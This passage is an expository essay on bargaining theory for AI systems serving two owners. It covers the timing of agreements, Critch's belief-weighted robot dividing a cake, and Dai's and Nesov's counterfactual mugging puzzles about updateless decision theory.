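Even with unlimited computing power, one party may have good reason to wait. Suppose states C and D are equally likely, and both agents get 0 in either state if they fail to agree. In C they can divide one unit of utility in any way, so the frontier is *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1. In D the first agent can get at most 0.6 and the second at most 0.2, and they can reach both maximums together.

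If they wait, Nash's rule gives (0.5, 0.5) in C and (0.6, 0.2) in D, so their expected utilities are (0.55, 0.35). If they bargain early, the frontier of expected utilities is a straight line from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6), on which the two utilities add up to 0.9. Nash's rule then picks (0.45, 0.45), which requires agent 1 to accept only 0.3 in C to compensate agent 2 for agent 1's better luck in D. Bargaining early therefore lowers agent 1's expected utility by 0.1 and raises agent 2's by 0.1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule shifts utility in the same direction, but by less, with (0.55, 0.35) if they wait and about (0.51, 0.39) if they do not.

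Agent 2 does better by bargaining early because it can threaten to withhold its consent in both states at once, when agent 1 has more to lose overall. But the threat works only if refusing the early deal rules out a later one. If the agents can still bargain later, agent 1 will refuse and wait. The true disagreement point is then (0.55, 0.35), which is already on the frontier, so an early deal can't make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

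If parties who refuse an early agreement can still bargain late, early bargaining cannot hurt anyone, since neither rule gives a party less than it would get by refusing. It can also help, as it does for Anna and Ben, who expect (33, 10) if they wait. With waiting as the disagreement point, Nash's rule applied early gives them (36.5, 11.75). If refusal would instead leave them to build their own systems, with 12 for Anna and 2 for Ben, the same rule gives (34, 13). Both agreements are better for both builders than waiting, but Ben would prefer that refusal end the talks for good, while Anna would want them to be able to resume.

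Vaniver suggested that two people facing two lotteries should find the range of acceptable weights for each lottery and pick a pair of weights from the overlap. This test distinguishes the two examples. In state C, only equal weights support an even split. In D, any weights support (0.6, 0.2), because there is no other efficient outcome. Equal weights therefore fit both late bargains, and waiting wastes nothing. But Anna and Ben's late bargain requires Ben's weight to be twice Anna's if *r* is 2 and four times hers if *r* is 4. No pair of weights fits both, so Anna and Ben can improve on waiting.

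Late bargaining may not be the disagreement point, since one party might bind itself never to negotiate again, or the AI might already be running by the time the facts are known. These possibilities make no difference in Dai's paperclip puzzle, because agents who wait keep what they control.

### Rules that settle the timing

The agents in states C and D quarrel over when to apply Nash's rule, although they accept the rule itself. Myerson's two theorems show how hard it is to find a rule that avoids such quarrels. Let *S* and *T* be the feasible sets in two states, the first of which has probability *p*, and let *F* be the rule. If the agents wait, they expect *p* *F*(*S*) + (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*). If they agree early, they choose from the set *pS* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which contains every average of a point in *S* and a point in *T*, weighted by the probabilities. Linearity requires

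*F*(*pS* + (1 − *p*)*T*) = *p* *F*(*S*) + (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*),

and concavity replaces the equals sign with "at least as much for each agent".

Linearity leads an efficient rule to use fixed weights. Suppose a rule picks points in *S* and *T* that no single pair of weights supports. The agents could then trade a loss in one state for a larger gain in the other, as Anna and Ben could, so the average of the two points is inefficient. Linearity would force the rule to pick that average before the state is known. An efficient linear rule must therefore pick points supported by the same weights, whatever the two states are, which makes it utilitarian.

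Those weights have to be set before anyone has seen a frontier, and Dai said bargaining could not provide such weights. Setting them requires comparing two people's utilities, which have no common unit. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that people could manipulate the result by rescaling the utilities they declare. If the weights are equal and an AI can give either Anna a utility of 60 or Ben a utility of 20, Anna gets everything. If Ben multiplies all his declared utilities by four, his best outcome counts as 80 and he gets everything instead, though his preferences are the same.

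Concavity also allows egalitarian rules, which give both agents the largest equal gain they can reach. If that gain is *s* in one state and *t* in the other, agents who agree early can each get the average of *s* and *t*, so their best equal gain is at least that average and may be much larger. In states A and B from the previous section, where one agent can get 10 units and the other only 1, an egalitarian rule gives each agent about 0.91 if they wait and 5 if they agree early.

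An egalitarian rule also depends on comparing utilities, and it can be wasteful. Baris (2012), in *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining*, imagines two travellers who find ten gallons of water in the Sahara. One has room for nine gallons and the other for three. A strict egalitarian rule gives them three each and leaves four in the desert. In state D the same rule would give both agents 0.2 and waste 0.4 that agent 1 could have had without making agent 2 worse off. The rule is efficient only in the weak sense that no alternative is better for both.

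Myerson's second theorem excludes all other rules for anyone who also wants Nash's fourth axiom, which says that removing unchosen options should not change the choice. Nash's rule satisfies that axiom but violates concavity, as agent 1 found in states C and D.

Baris and Pivato both defend a compromise, the relative utilitarian solution. It measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could gain and maximizes the sum of the fractions, so rescaling a utility function has no effect. Baris shows that this solution makes timing irrelevant as long as each party's maximum is the same in every possible bargaining problem. Pivato imagines someone choosing one rule for an endless random series of bargains, with an equal chance of being on either side of each. For a certain class of series, this person would do best under relative utilitarianism, unless they were willing to compare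 utilities directly, in which case ordinary utilitarianism would be better. But Anna does not have an equal chance of being in Ben's position, and the maxima often differ between problems, as they do between C and D. There, the relative utilitarian solution, applied before the facts are known, gives agent 2 all of C. Agent 1 then expects only 0.3, less than under either standard rule.

### The Perles-Maschler solution

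In 1981, the mathematicians Micha Perles and Michael Maschler proposed a bargaining rule for two parties that does not require comparing their utilities and ensures that neither loses by agreeing early. They required that combining two simultaneous bargains leave neither party with less than the total it would get by bargaining separately. Since the rule's result also does not depend on the units of utility, the same guarantee covers two states that might occur with given probabilities.

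The solution is the point where two people would meet if they walked towards each other along the frontier at the same speed, one starting from agent 1's best efficient point and the other from agent 2's. For this purpose, a straight stretch along which agent 1's utility changes by *x* and agent 2's by *y* has length √(*xy*). Changing the units of one agent's utility multiplies every length by the same factor, so the meeting point stays the same.

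On a straight frontier, the Perles-Maschler rule always picks the midpoint. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also pick the midpoint if each end of the frontier leaves one agent with exactly its disagreement utility, as in state C, but not on the early frontier for C and D. That frontier runs from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6). Its midpoint, (0.55, 0.35), is also what the agents expect if they wait, so under the Perles-Maschler rule they have no reason to disagree about when to bargain.

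When early agreement creates a gain, both agents receive part of it. Suppose again that the states are A and B, but that A, where agent 1 can get 10 units and agent 2 only 1, has a probability of three quarters. If the agents wait, they expect (3.875, 1.625). The early frontier has two straight stretches, from (7.75, 0) to (7.5, 2.5) and from there to (0, 3.25). Their lengths are √(0.25 × 2.5), about 0.79, and √(7.5 × 0.75), about 2.37. Half the total is 1.58, so the walker from agent 1's end covers the short stretch and a third of the long one. The walkers meet at (5, 2.75), which is better for both agents than waiting. Nash's rule, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, would pick the corner at (7.5, 2.5), which is also better for both than waiting but gives agent 1 much more than the meeting point does.

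Perles and Maschler had to give up Nash's fourth axiom, which is why Myerson's second theorem does not apply to their rule. If two agents are dividing one unit, both their rule and Nash's choose (0.5, 0.5). If every division that gives agent 2 more than 0.8 is then ruled out, the frontier runs from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8). Nash's rule still chooses (0.5, 0.5), but Perles and Maschler's chooses the midpoint of the new frontier, (0.6, 0.4). Agent 2 therefore loses 0.1 because of the removal of options that neither rule would have chosen. One defence of this change is that agent 2's prospects have become worse, and Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up the same axiom for a similar reason.

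A more serious limit is that the Perles-Maschler solution works only for two parties, so two builders could not use it if they took on a third partner. Perles proved in 1982 that no rule for three or more people can combine its guarantee about timing with the other standard properties.

### Contracts signed with half the facts

Bargaining often takes place at what economists call the interim stage, when each party knows its own circumstances but not the other's. Parties who want to wait can sign a contract at this stage that promises the Nash outcome for whatever state turns up. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, show that such contracts are generically inefficient when the frontiers are smooth. Even if one happens to be efficient, rescaling one party's utility in a single state makes it inefficient, provided that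 each party has at least two possible types of private information. The rescaling doesn't change the outcome that Nash's rule picks in that state, but it changes the terms on which the parties could trade gains in one state for gains in another.

In their example, a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier divide future profits. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each gives the other an even chance of having new parts, and both facts become public before production starts. The manufacturer cares only about expected money. The supplier is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its income in millions of dollars. The table compares what the supplier would receive, in millions, under the late Nash outcome and two solutions designed for the interim stage, one by Harsanyi and Reinhard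 Selten and the other by Myerson.

| Chip | Other components | Profit | Late Nash | Harsanyi-Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New | Old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New | New | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Nash's rule always gives the supplier a third of the profit, so the supplier's income varies by half a million dollars either way, depending on the manufacturer's components. Myerson's solution removes this risk by paying the supplier a fixed 3.5 million for an old chip and 4.5 million for a new one. The manufacturer expects 8 million under both contracts, whatever components it has, so it can insure the supplier for free.

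The waste is small in this case. The supplier would give up only about $18,000 of its steady $3.5 million with an old chip, or about $14,000 of its $4.5 million with a new one, before it preferred the late Nash contract. The loss from waiting depends on how risk-averse the parties are and how much is at stake, and the general result does not quantify it.

de Clippel and colleagues also examine whether bargainers would reach an efficient contract by themselves. In their model, each party proposes a contract covering all the states and then either accepts the other's terms or insists on its own, at the risk of getting no deal. As that risk shrinks, some of the equilibria in which the parties always agree approach an efficient contract, and under mild conditions that contract has to be a Myerson solution. An earlier model by Akira Okada led to the late Nash outcome instead. de Clippel and colleagues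 attribute this to strong assumptions, among them that a party's offers do not change as it learns more.

Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays the supplier 4 million in every state, which protects it even from the risk of having an old chip. If the supplier signed before knowing which chip it would have, this would be the best of the three contracts for it, with an expected utility of 2, compared with about 1.996 under Myerson's and 1.992 under the late Nash contract. Once the supplier knows it will have the new chip, this contract is the worst of the three, because it still gives a utility of 2 while even the late Nash contract gives about 2.12.

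## What changes when the two agents hold different beliefs

In most of the examples so far, both agents assign the same probabilities to the facts they do not yet know. But Anna and Ben may well disagree about such facts, which gives them something extra to trade. Each can give up influence over the AI in the case they think unlikely in return for more influence in the case they think likely, and both will expect to gain. Critch showed that a machine cannot keep one fixed pair of weights on its owners' interests if they are to make every such trade that benefits them both.

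### A bet on a cake

In Critch's example, a robot is about to divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake will look slightly red or slightly green through the robot's sensors, but the tint makes no difference to the cake itself. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of red, and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance of green.

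They could tell the robot to split the cake whatever it sees, which gives each of them 20. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy. If they wait until the robot has seen the cake, they lose this opportunity and split the cake under Nash's rule, with no cake for either as the disagreement point.

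### How the weights follow the evidence

In Critch's general set-up, each player has a separate model of the world, which is a partially observable Markov decision process. It specifies the environment's possible hidden states, the chance that each action will change one state into another, the chance of each observation in each state, and the player's utility for every possible history. The two models must share the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that both players can evaluate any policy, but they can differ in everything else.

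The players also have common knowledge of the machine's policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Critch calls this assumption critical, because people normally revise their beliefs when they see how the other side bargains. He assumes that the players have already done so and still disagree.

Each player judges a policy by their own beliefs, so an efficient policy maximizes *w*₁*E*₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂*E*₂[*u*₂], where *E*₁ uses player 1's probabilities and *E*₂ uses player 2's. Critch reinterprets this sum with an imaginary coin, tossed before anything else happens, which lands on side 1 with probability *w*₁ and on side 2 with probability *w*₂. The side it lands on picks the player whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility alone counts. A single decision-maker who could not see the coin would have the weighted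 sum as its expected utility, so the policies that are efficient for the two players are those that are optimal for this decision-maker.

A rational decision-maker deals with an unseen coin by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each side by the probability of the observations given that side. After a history *h*, the machine must therefore choose the action *a* that maximizes

*w*₁ *P*₁(*h*) *E*₁[*u*₁ | *h*, *a*] + *w*₂ *P*₂(*h*) *E*₂[*u*₂ | *h*, *a*],

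where *P*₁(*h*) is the probability that player 1 gave to the machine's observations, given the actions it took, and *P*₂(*h*) is the same for player 2. The formula is a recursion because the expectations assume that the machine will follow the same rule at every later step, so one has to solve it backwards from the last step.

Each observation multiplies a player's weight by the probability that player assigned to it. As a result, the machine relies more on the forecasts of the player who predicts better and also gives more weight to that player's goals. If the two players have the same beliefs, *P*₁(*h*) and *P*₂(*h*) are always equal, so the common factor doesn't affect the choice and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

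The coin links facts to values in an odd way, since either player 1 has both the correct beliefs about the world and the correct goals, or player 2 has both. Critch treats the coin as a fiction, but he speculates that someone unconsciously compromising between several outlooks in this way might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question.

The table applies the rule to the cake, with starting weights of one half each.

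| Tint | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score for all to Alice | Score for half each | Score for all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

The robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the tint. It would do the same for any starting weights that gave Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 of the total. One person gets the whole cake when their weight is more than twice the other's, and seeing the tint multiplies the ratio of their weights by nine in favor of whoever predicted it.

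Fixed weights cannot reproduce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below one third, Bob gets every cake and Alice expects nothing. Between one third and two thirds, the robot splits every cake, and above two thirds, Alice gets them all. At exactly one third, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could then use the tint to choose between the two, but Alice would never get more than half a cake, so she could not expect more than 20. At two thirds, the same is true of Bob. Under any fixed pair of weights, at least one of them therefore expects 20 or less, whereas this policy lets both expect 27.

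A small disagreement makes no difference to a single cake. If Alice and Bob each gave only 60% probability to the tint they expected, the bet would be worth 18 to each, less than a split, and the tint would change the ratio of their weights by a factor of only 1.5. But these changes multiply over a long series of cakes. Suppose the tints are independent and neither agent ever revises the 60%. Once reds outnumber greens by two, Alice's weight is 2.25 times Bob's and she gets whole cakes. After 60 reds and 40 greens, her weight is about 3,300 times his. If both learned from the tints, their forecasts would converge and the weights would stabilize, but whoever had lost influence by then would not get it back.

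### A trial on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, proved the same result again and tested it with a two-owner agent on a simulated grid with two possible goals. The first owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the grid was slippery, so that one move in five would go wrong. Desai and colleagues ran the agent on both kinds of grid.

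On the grid where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. The first owner had given each success a probability of 100% and the second only 80%, so each successful move multiplied the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's by 1.25. After eight moves the ratio had grown about sixfold, and the agent changed course for goal 1. On the slippery grid, the first move failed. The first owner had considered that impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero. If they had given failure a 1% probability, the slip would have cut their weight by a factor of 20 relative to the second owner's, and later successes could have restored it.

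Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate what the losing owner still expected. On the grid where moves always succeeded, the second owner was still convinced that the grid was slippery. This owner expected the agent to reach goal 2 until the agent changed course, and then expected much less. The researchers note that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment used one small grid and gave the agent both owners' models in advance, so it checks the algorithm but provides little evidence about real disputes.

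In the paper's public NeurIPS 2018 reviews, two of the three reviewers doubted that owners could state their beliefs as precisely as the method requires. One of them added that people often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The other thought that the method removed a motive for cheating, because an owner whose stated model predicts badly loses influence.

In the cake example, Alice still has a motive to misreport her beliefs. Suppose that the starting weights are equal and Bob reports truthfully, while Alice expects red but claims to find both tints equally likely. If the cake looks red, her weight is five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it looks green, Bob's weight is only 1.8 times hers, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. By his, Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than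 the 20 he would get if they had agreed to split the cake whatever its color. Critch avoids this problem in his theorem by assuming that each player knows the other's beliefs, and leaves honest reporting to future work.

### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the tint. The bet is better than a split for Alice only if red has a probability above two thirds, and for Bob only if green does. If the true probability of red is *q*, Alice can expect 30*q* and Bob 30(1 − *q*), which add up to 30, while a split gives them 40 in total. At least one of them has therefore accepted a bad deal, and both have if the two tints are equally likely.

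Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that society need not respect such agreements. The Pareto principle has society follow any preference that everyone shares, and he objects that it does not distinguish agreement for the same reasons from agreement for different reasons, which he calls "spurious unanimity". The tribute *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident, even though what makes one side eager to fight should make the other want peace. Similarly, if Alice convinced Bob that red was 90% likely, he would value the bet at 3 and withdraw.

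In 2014, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a no-betting criterion to identify deals of this kind. Every party must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must be a single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. The bet on the cake fails the second condition because no value of *q* gives both Alice and Bob more than 20.

The early agreements in the previous sections do pass the criterion. In the example with states A and B, both agents prefer the trade at even odds. Dai's exchange of universes is better for both agents at all but extreme odds, so it would pass even if they disagreed strongly about the digit of pi. The criterion therefore doesn't weaken the argument for early agreement as insurance. It is also rather lenient, since the probabilities that justify a deal don't have to match anyone's beliefs or fit the evidence.

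One defence of the bet is that Alice and Bob both consent to it, knowing that they disagree. If they refuse it, each gets 20 instead of the 27 they expect by their own estimate. An outsider who stopped them would have to rely on a probability that at least one of them rejects. Mongin's objection is about what society should count as an improvement, whereas Alice and Bob are dividing their own cake.

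How much their consent is worth depends on why they disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities cannot still disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Alice and Bob's disagreement must therefore come at least partly from different starting probabilities. If Alice thinks Bob is as good a judge as she is, she has some reason to doubt her 90%. If both moved to even odds, they would value the bet at 15 and prefer to split the cake.

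The appeal to consent also requires actual consent. If Alice never made the bet and the cake turns out green, Bob can say only that she would have made it, and her reason would have been a belief he always thought was wrong.

### Combining beliefs and values separately

A group could try to avoid bets by separately combining its members' probabilities into one forecast and their utilities into one scale of values, then maximizing expected utility. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that this does not work in general. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. The group also had to adopt any probabilities that all its members shared, and its choices had to be Pareto-efficient. The group can meet these conditions only by copying one member's probabilities and ignoring everyone else's.

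In the cake example, a robot with one forecast and fixed weights has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one, because the color does not affect anyone's utility. Unless several divisions tie for best, it will divide both cakes the same way, so it cannot carry out the bet. Even copying Alice's forecast would not help, since with equal weights the robot would still split the cake and both owners would still prefer the bet.

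In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato explain a related theorem that Mongin proved in 1995. It builds on the statistician Leonard Savage's proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had one probability for each state of the world and one utility for each outcome. Suppose that two people and a social observer all satisfy these axioms, that the observer respects the Pareto principle, and that the two people rank at least one pair of prospects in the same way. Then, if the two people's utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical.

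Mongin and Pivato sketch the proof for two states. The observer's expected utility has one term for each state. The Pareto principle also makes it a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, which has four terms, one for each person in each state. These four terms can reduce to two for every prospect only if the two terms for each state share a factor. If the two people have the same probabilities, the probability of each state factors out and leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If they have the same utilities, the utilities factor out and leave a weighted average of the two people's probabilities. If they share neither, one of them must get no weight, which the Pareto principle rules out.

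The scores in the cake table show the same obstacle. Giving Alice the whole cake scores nine times as much if it is red as if it is green, which suggests a 90% probability of red. Giving Bob the whole cake scores nine times as much if it is green, which suggests a 10% probability of red, so no single probability fits both. Critch's robot can respect the Pareto principle because it does not have the single forecast and single scale of values that Savage's axioms would require.

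Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet instead gave up part of the Pareto principle. Their restricted Pareto condition, published in 2004, applies only to choices whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probabilities. The group can then combine beliefs and values separately. Its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

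The condition does not apply to the bet on the cake, because Alice and Bob disagree about the tint. With equal weights, a robot that followed this method would give red a 50% chance, value the bet at 15 for each owner and split the cake instead. The obvious objection is that the robot would be using a forecast neither owner believes to reject a policy they both prefer. Someone who trusts Alice and Bob equally might still consider 50% the best estimate, but the owners would first have to agree to be trusted equally.

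### Experts who want the same thing

The bet on the cake looks dubious partly because whatever one owner wins, the other loses. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021), a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, removes this conflict by studying experts who have the same utility function and disagree only about how the world works. One example is capital punishment, where estimates based on plausible statistical assumptions range from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lost. The experts will see new data before they act. They can bargain before seeing the data, over a rule that covers every possible result, or afterward, over what to do about the actual result. Nash's rule settles the bargain in both cases.

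Their simplest case has a status quo worth 0 and two new medical procedures. Procedure 1 does some good if theory 1 is true and more harm if theory 2 is true, and procedure 2 does the reverse. Suppose the benefit is 1 and the harm is 2. Expert 1 gives theory 1 a probability of 90%, and expert 2 gives it 10%. A trial will point to the true theory 80% of the time.

If the trial points to theory 1, expert 1 becomes 97% confident in it, but expert 2 only goes from 10% to 31%. A procedure is worth using only if its theory has a probability above two thirds, so expert 2 blocks procedure 1 and expert 1 blocks procedure 2. The same happens in reverse if the trial points to theory 2. Under late bargaining, the experts therefore keep the status quo whatever the trial finds, and both get 0. But before the trial, both would agree to follow its result. This rule does good 80% of the time and harm 20%,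 so it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, whichever theory is true.

More data would narrow the gap but not close it. With three independent trials, experts who bargained early would follow the majority of the trials and expect about 0.69, while those who bargained late would act only if all three agreed and expect about 0.50.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo attribute the difference to how much weight each expert gets. They show that Nash's rule picks the treatment a planner would choose by averaging the experts' beliefs, with weights inversely proportional to how much each expert expects to gain, so pessimists count for more. If the experts bargain before the new data arrive, the data change the weights according to how well each expert predicted them, as in Critch's recursion. In the example, expert 1 gave a 74% chance to a result in favour of theory 1, and expert 2 gave it 26%. Averaging their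 revised opinions with the updated weights gives theory 1 a probability of 80%, which is high enough to act on. With equal weights, the average would be only 64%, and the planner would keep the status quo.

If the experts bargain late, their weights depend only on what they now expect to gain, not on how well they predicted the data. The more sceptical expert therefore tends to hold the others back. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that with two theories, informative data and a smoothly curved frontier, late bargaining always responds less to the evidence than early bargaining would. Some other rule would also give a better result under both theories, and so would be better whatever one believes about which theory is true.

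Mongin's objection has much less force here, because in the example the early rule is better than late bargaining whichever expert is right. The experts still agree for opposite reasons, since each expects the trial to support their own theory, but neither's expected gain depends on the other being wrong. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo argue that this kind of speculation may be essential to good collective decisions. Their result for more than two theories is weaker. If two experts disagree enough about what data to expect, late bargaining is inefficient, but only judged by the experts' own beliefs, so part of the gain from bargaining early may again come from betting.

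Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider early bargaining unrealistic in many settings because the experts must plan for all possible data and then refuse to renegotiate. However, some journals and government agencies already require something similar when they make researchers commit to a plan of analysis before seeing their results.

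## Acting on a deal that was never made

Alice and Bob can refuse to bet on a cake, and Anna and Ben can choose when to bargain. Dai's paperclip maximizer has no such choice, because it already knows the digit of pi when the staples maximizer proposes an exchange. If it handed over the universe now, it would lose 10¹⁰ paperclips and gain none. The discussion under Dai's post was mainly about whether it should do so anyway.

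### An agent that would rewrite itself

Dai supported the staples maximizer's case with the version of the story in which Omega offers early on to replace the paperclip maximizer with a program that will give up the universe. An agent that could not yet calculate the digit would gladly accept. Dai put this to Vladimir Nesov, who had argued that an agent should keep everything if it knows the digit. An agent with Nesov's view would want to abandon that view at the first opportunity. A sound decision theory, or general rule for choosing actions, should not give an agent a reason to replace it.

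Dai had himself proposed two versions of an updateless decision theory. He said an agent using one version would rewrite itself when it got the early offer, while an agent using the other would hand over control without needing to rewrite itself. If handing over control is a mistake, both versions are wrong.

Nesov first asked why the agent should decide anything early if it can wait until it is able to calculate the digit. He made exceptions for an agent that expects to have less computing power later, or that needs to convince others who could not follow its later reasoning. Dai answered that the agent has to accept or refuse Omega's offer while it still doesn't know the digit.

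Another commenter took a position in between, arguing that a designer who could not calculate the digit should have built a paperclip maximizer that accepts the exchange. If the agent finds itself refusing, its designer made a mistake and was lucky, and the agent can be glad of the extra paperclips. But it should then rewrite itself to accept such exchanges in future. This position is consistent, though the staples maximizer still gets nothing in the current exchange.

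### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, had already described a simpler case with one agent and some money. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

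and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails.

Nesov ruled out some easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so the agent cannot earn a reputation. The coin is also deterministic. Even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and different results can occur in different branches of reality, this coin lands tails in practically all of them, so the agent cannot justify paying by supposing that copies of it elsewhere are collecting $10,000.

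One commenter defended paying by imagining the opposite announcement, in which Omega says it would have handed over $10,000 but predicted a refusal. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the kind of person who pays, and being that kind of person means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter replied that the two announcements are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed. Philosophers have long debated the underlying question of whether the past benefit of a plan is a reason to carry it out.

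A different objection introduces a second being, which the commenters called No-mega. It gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent might meet either of them, paying is the better policy only if No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega. An updateless agent judges policies by its earlier beliefs, so a defender of paying can't rely on the fact that Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't. The agent must already have thought that Omega was more likely.

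Dai's puzzle replaces the mugging's coin with a digit of pi, and Omega's automatic payment with a choice by another agent.

### Predicting what an agent would do if arithmetic were different

The first change also appears earlier, in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because the digit is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in the even case.

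It is hard to say what Omega should predict here. Suppose Omega plays the game with the next digit, which is 5, and the agent plans to pay only if the digit is odd. If Omega simply runs the agent's program, the program finds that the digit is odd and pays. The agent would then collect $10,000, although it plans never to pay in the case where Omega would ask.

In Nesov's solution, Omega finds the part of the program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with its opposite and runs the rest. The modified program refuses to pay, so it gets nothing. To win the money, an agent has to be willing to pay even when its own calculation seems to show that the digit is even.

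A commenter asked how Omega would handle a counterfactual in which 1 is even. A program might rely on 1 being odd everywhere, so there is no single answer to replace. The commenter concluded that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if 1 were even, or if a digit of pi were different, and that Omega's prediction depends on how somebody programmed Omega. Nesov thought this was a matter of degree. An agent's knowledge of a distant digit of pi is easy to isolate because it comes from one procedure, while its knowledge about the number 1 is much more widespread.

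Another method, from the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is to compare proofs. If the digit is odd, anything follows from the assumption that it is even, including both that the agent pays and that it refuses. Omega could go by whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. A commenter objected that this might penalize an agent just because the digit was easy to calculate. One answer is that a fact easier to settle than the agent's own behavior can't serve as a coin flip, because the agent would have known it before it could commit to anything.

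Dai thought his own puzzle avoided this difficulty, because one can state it without saying how Omega makes predictions. But the paperclip maximizer still has to judge what the staples maximizer would have done if the digit had been even. Dai replied, correctly, that this is part of the solution and doesn't have to be in the problem statement, but anyone solving the puzzle still has to make that judgment.

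### A program and its successor

One participant in the discussion under Dai's post turned the argument about rewriting into six steps, using the mugging with a digit of pi:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. An AI can commit itself by writing the program that will act in its place.
3. Suppose, then, that an AI has to write a program P that will face the mugging. P will be able to calculate the digit, the AI cannot, and the AI gets whatever P wins or loses.
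4. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether P should pay if Omega asks.
5. Deciding that P should pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
6. An AI that bets on unknown digits at even odds would accept. It should therefore also pay when it faces the mugging itself, even if it can already calculate the digit.

Nesov objected to step 4 on the grounds that P will be able to calculate the digit, so the AI could tell P to act on the result. Another commenter pointed out that Omega asks for payment only when the digit is odd, so an instruction to pay if asked already covers the only case in which P has to act. The argument's author had at first conceded that Nesov's objection was fatal, but then took this back.

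Nesov accepted that the AI has only one thing to decide, but thought P should refuse, because when Omega asks for the money, P learns that an even digit was never possible, so the $10,000 should count for nothing. He admitted that updateless decision theory had not yet dealt with strategies where reaching one branch changes what the others are worth. His reply explains why P might not want to pay, but it does not help the AI that has to write P, because Omega has not yet asked for anything and the AI still thinks either result is possible.

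The author also wondered whether the argument showed only that it is strange to express ignorance of mathematics as a probability. The axioms of arithmetic determine the digit, so someone who was certain of the axioms and followed all their consequences could not give it a 50% chance of being odd. A commenter replied that 50% is reasonable for someone who has not done the calculation. An agent that refused to assign any probability to the digit would also have trouble judging ordinary bets that depend on it.

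The argument depends mainly on step 1. Steps 2 to 5 concern an AI that cannot calculate the digit, and most people would agree that it should write a program that pays. Only step 1 extends this conclusion to an AI that can calculate it, so someone who thinks the paperclip maximizer should keep its universe will deny that step. The argument is still useful because it shows that an agent that denies step 1 would want its successors to behave differently from itself.

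Accepting step 1 also has a drawback, as *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* acknowledges. An updateless AI would have to fix its probabilities for mathematical statements at the start and keep acting on them forever. It might give up real resources to help copies of itself in a world it now knows to be as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5. How far back such an agent should go in disregarding what it knows is a separate problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes how the same author worked on the puzzle with Paul Christiano and others the following year, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

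### Knowledge that both agents share

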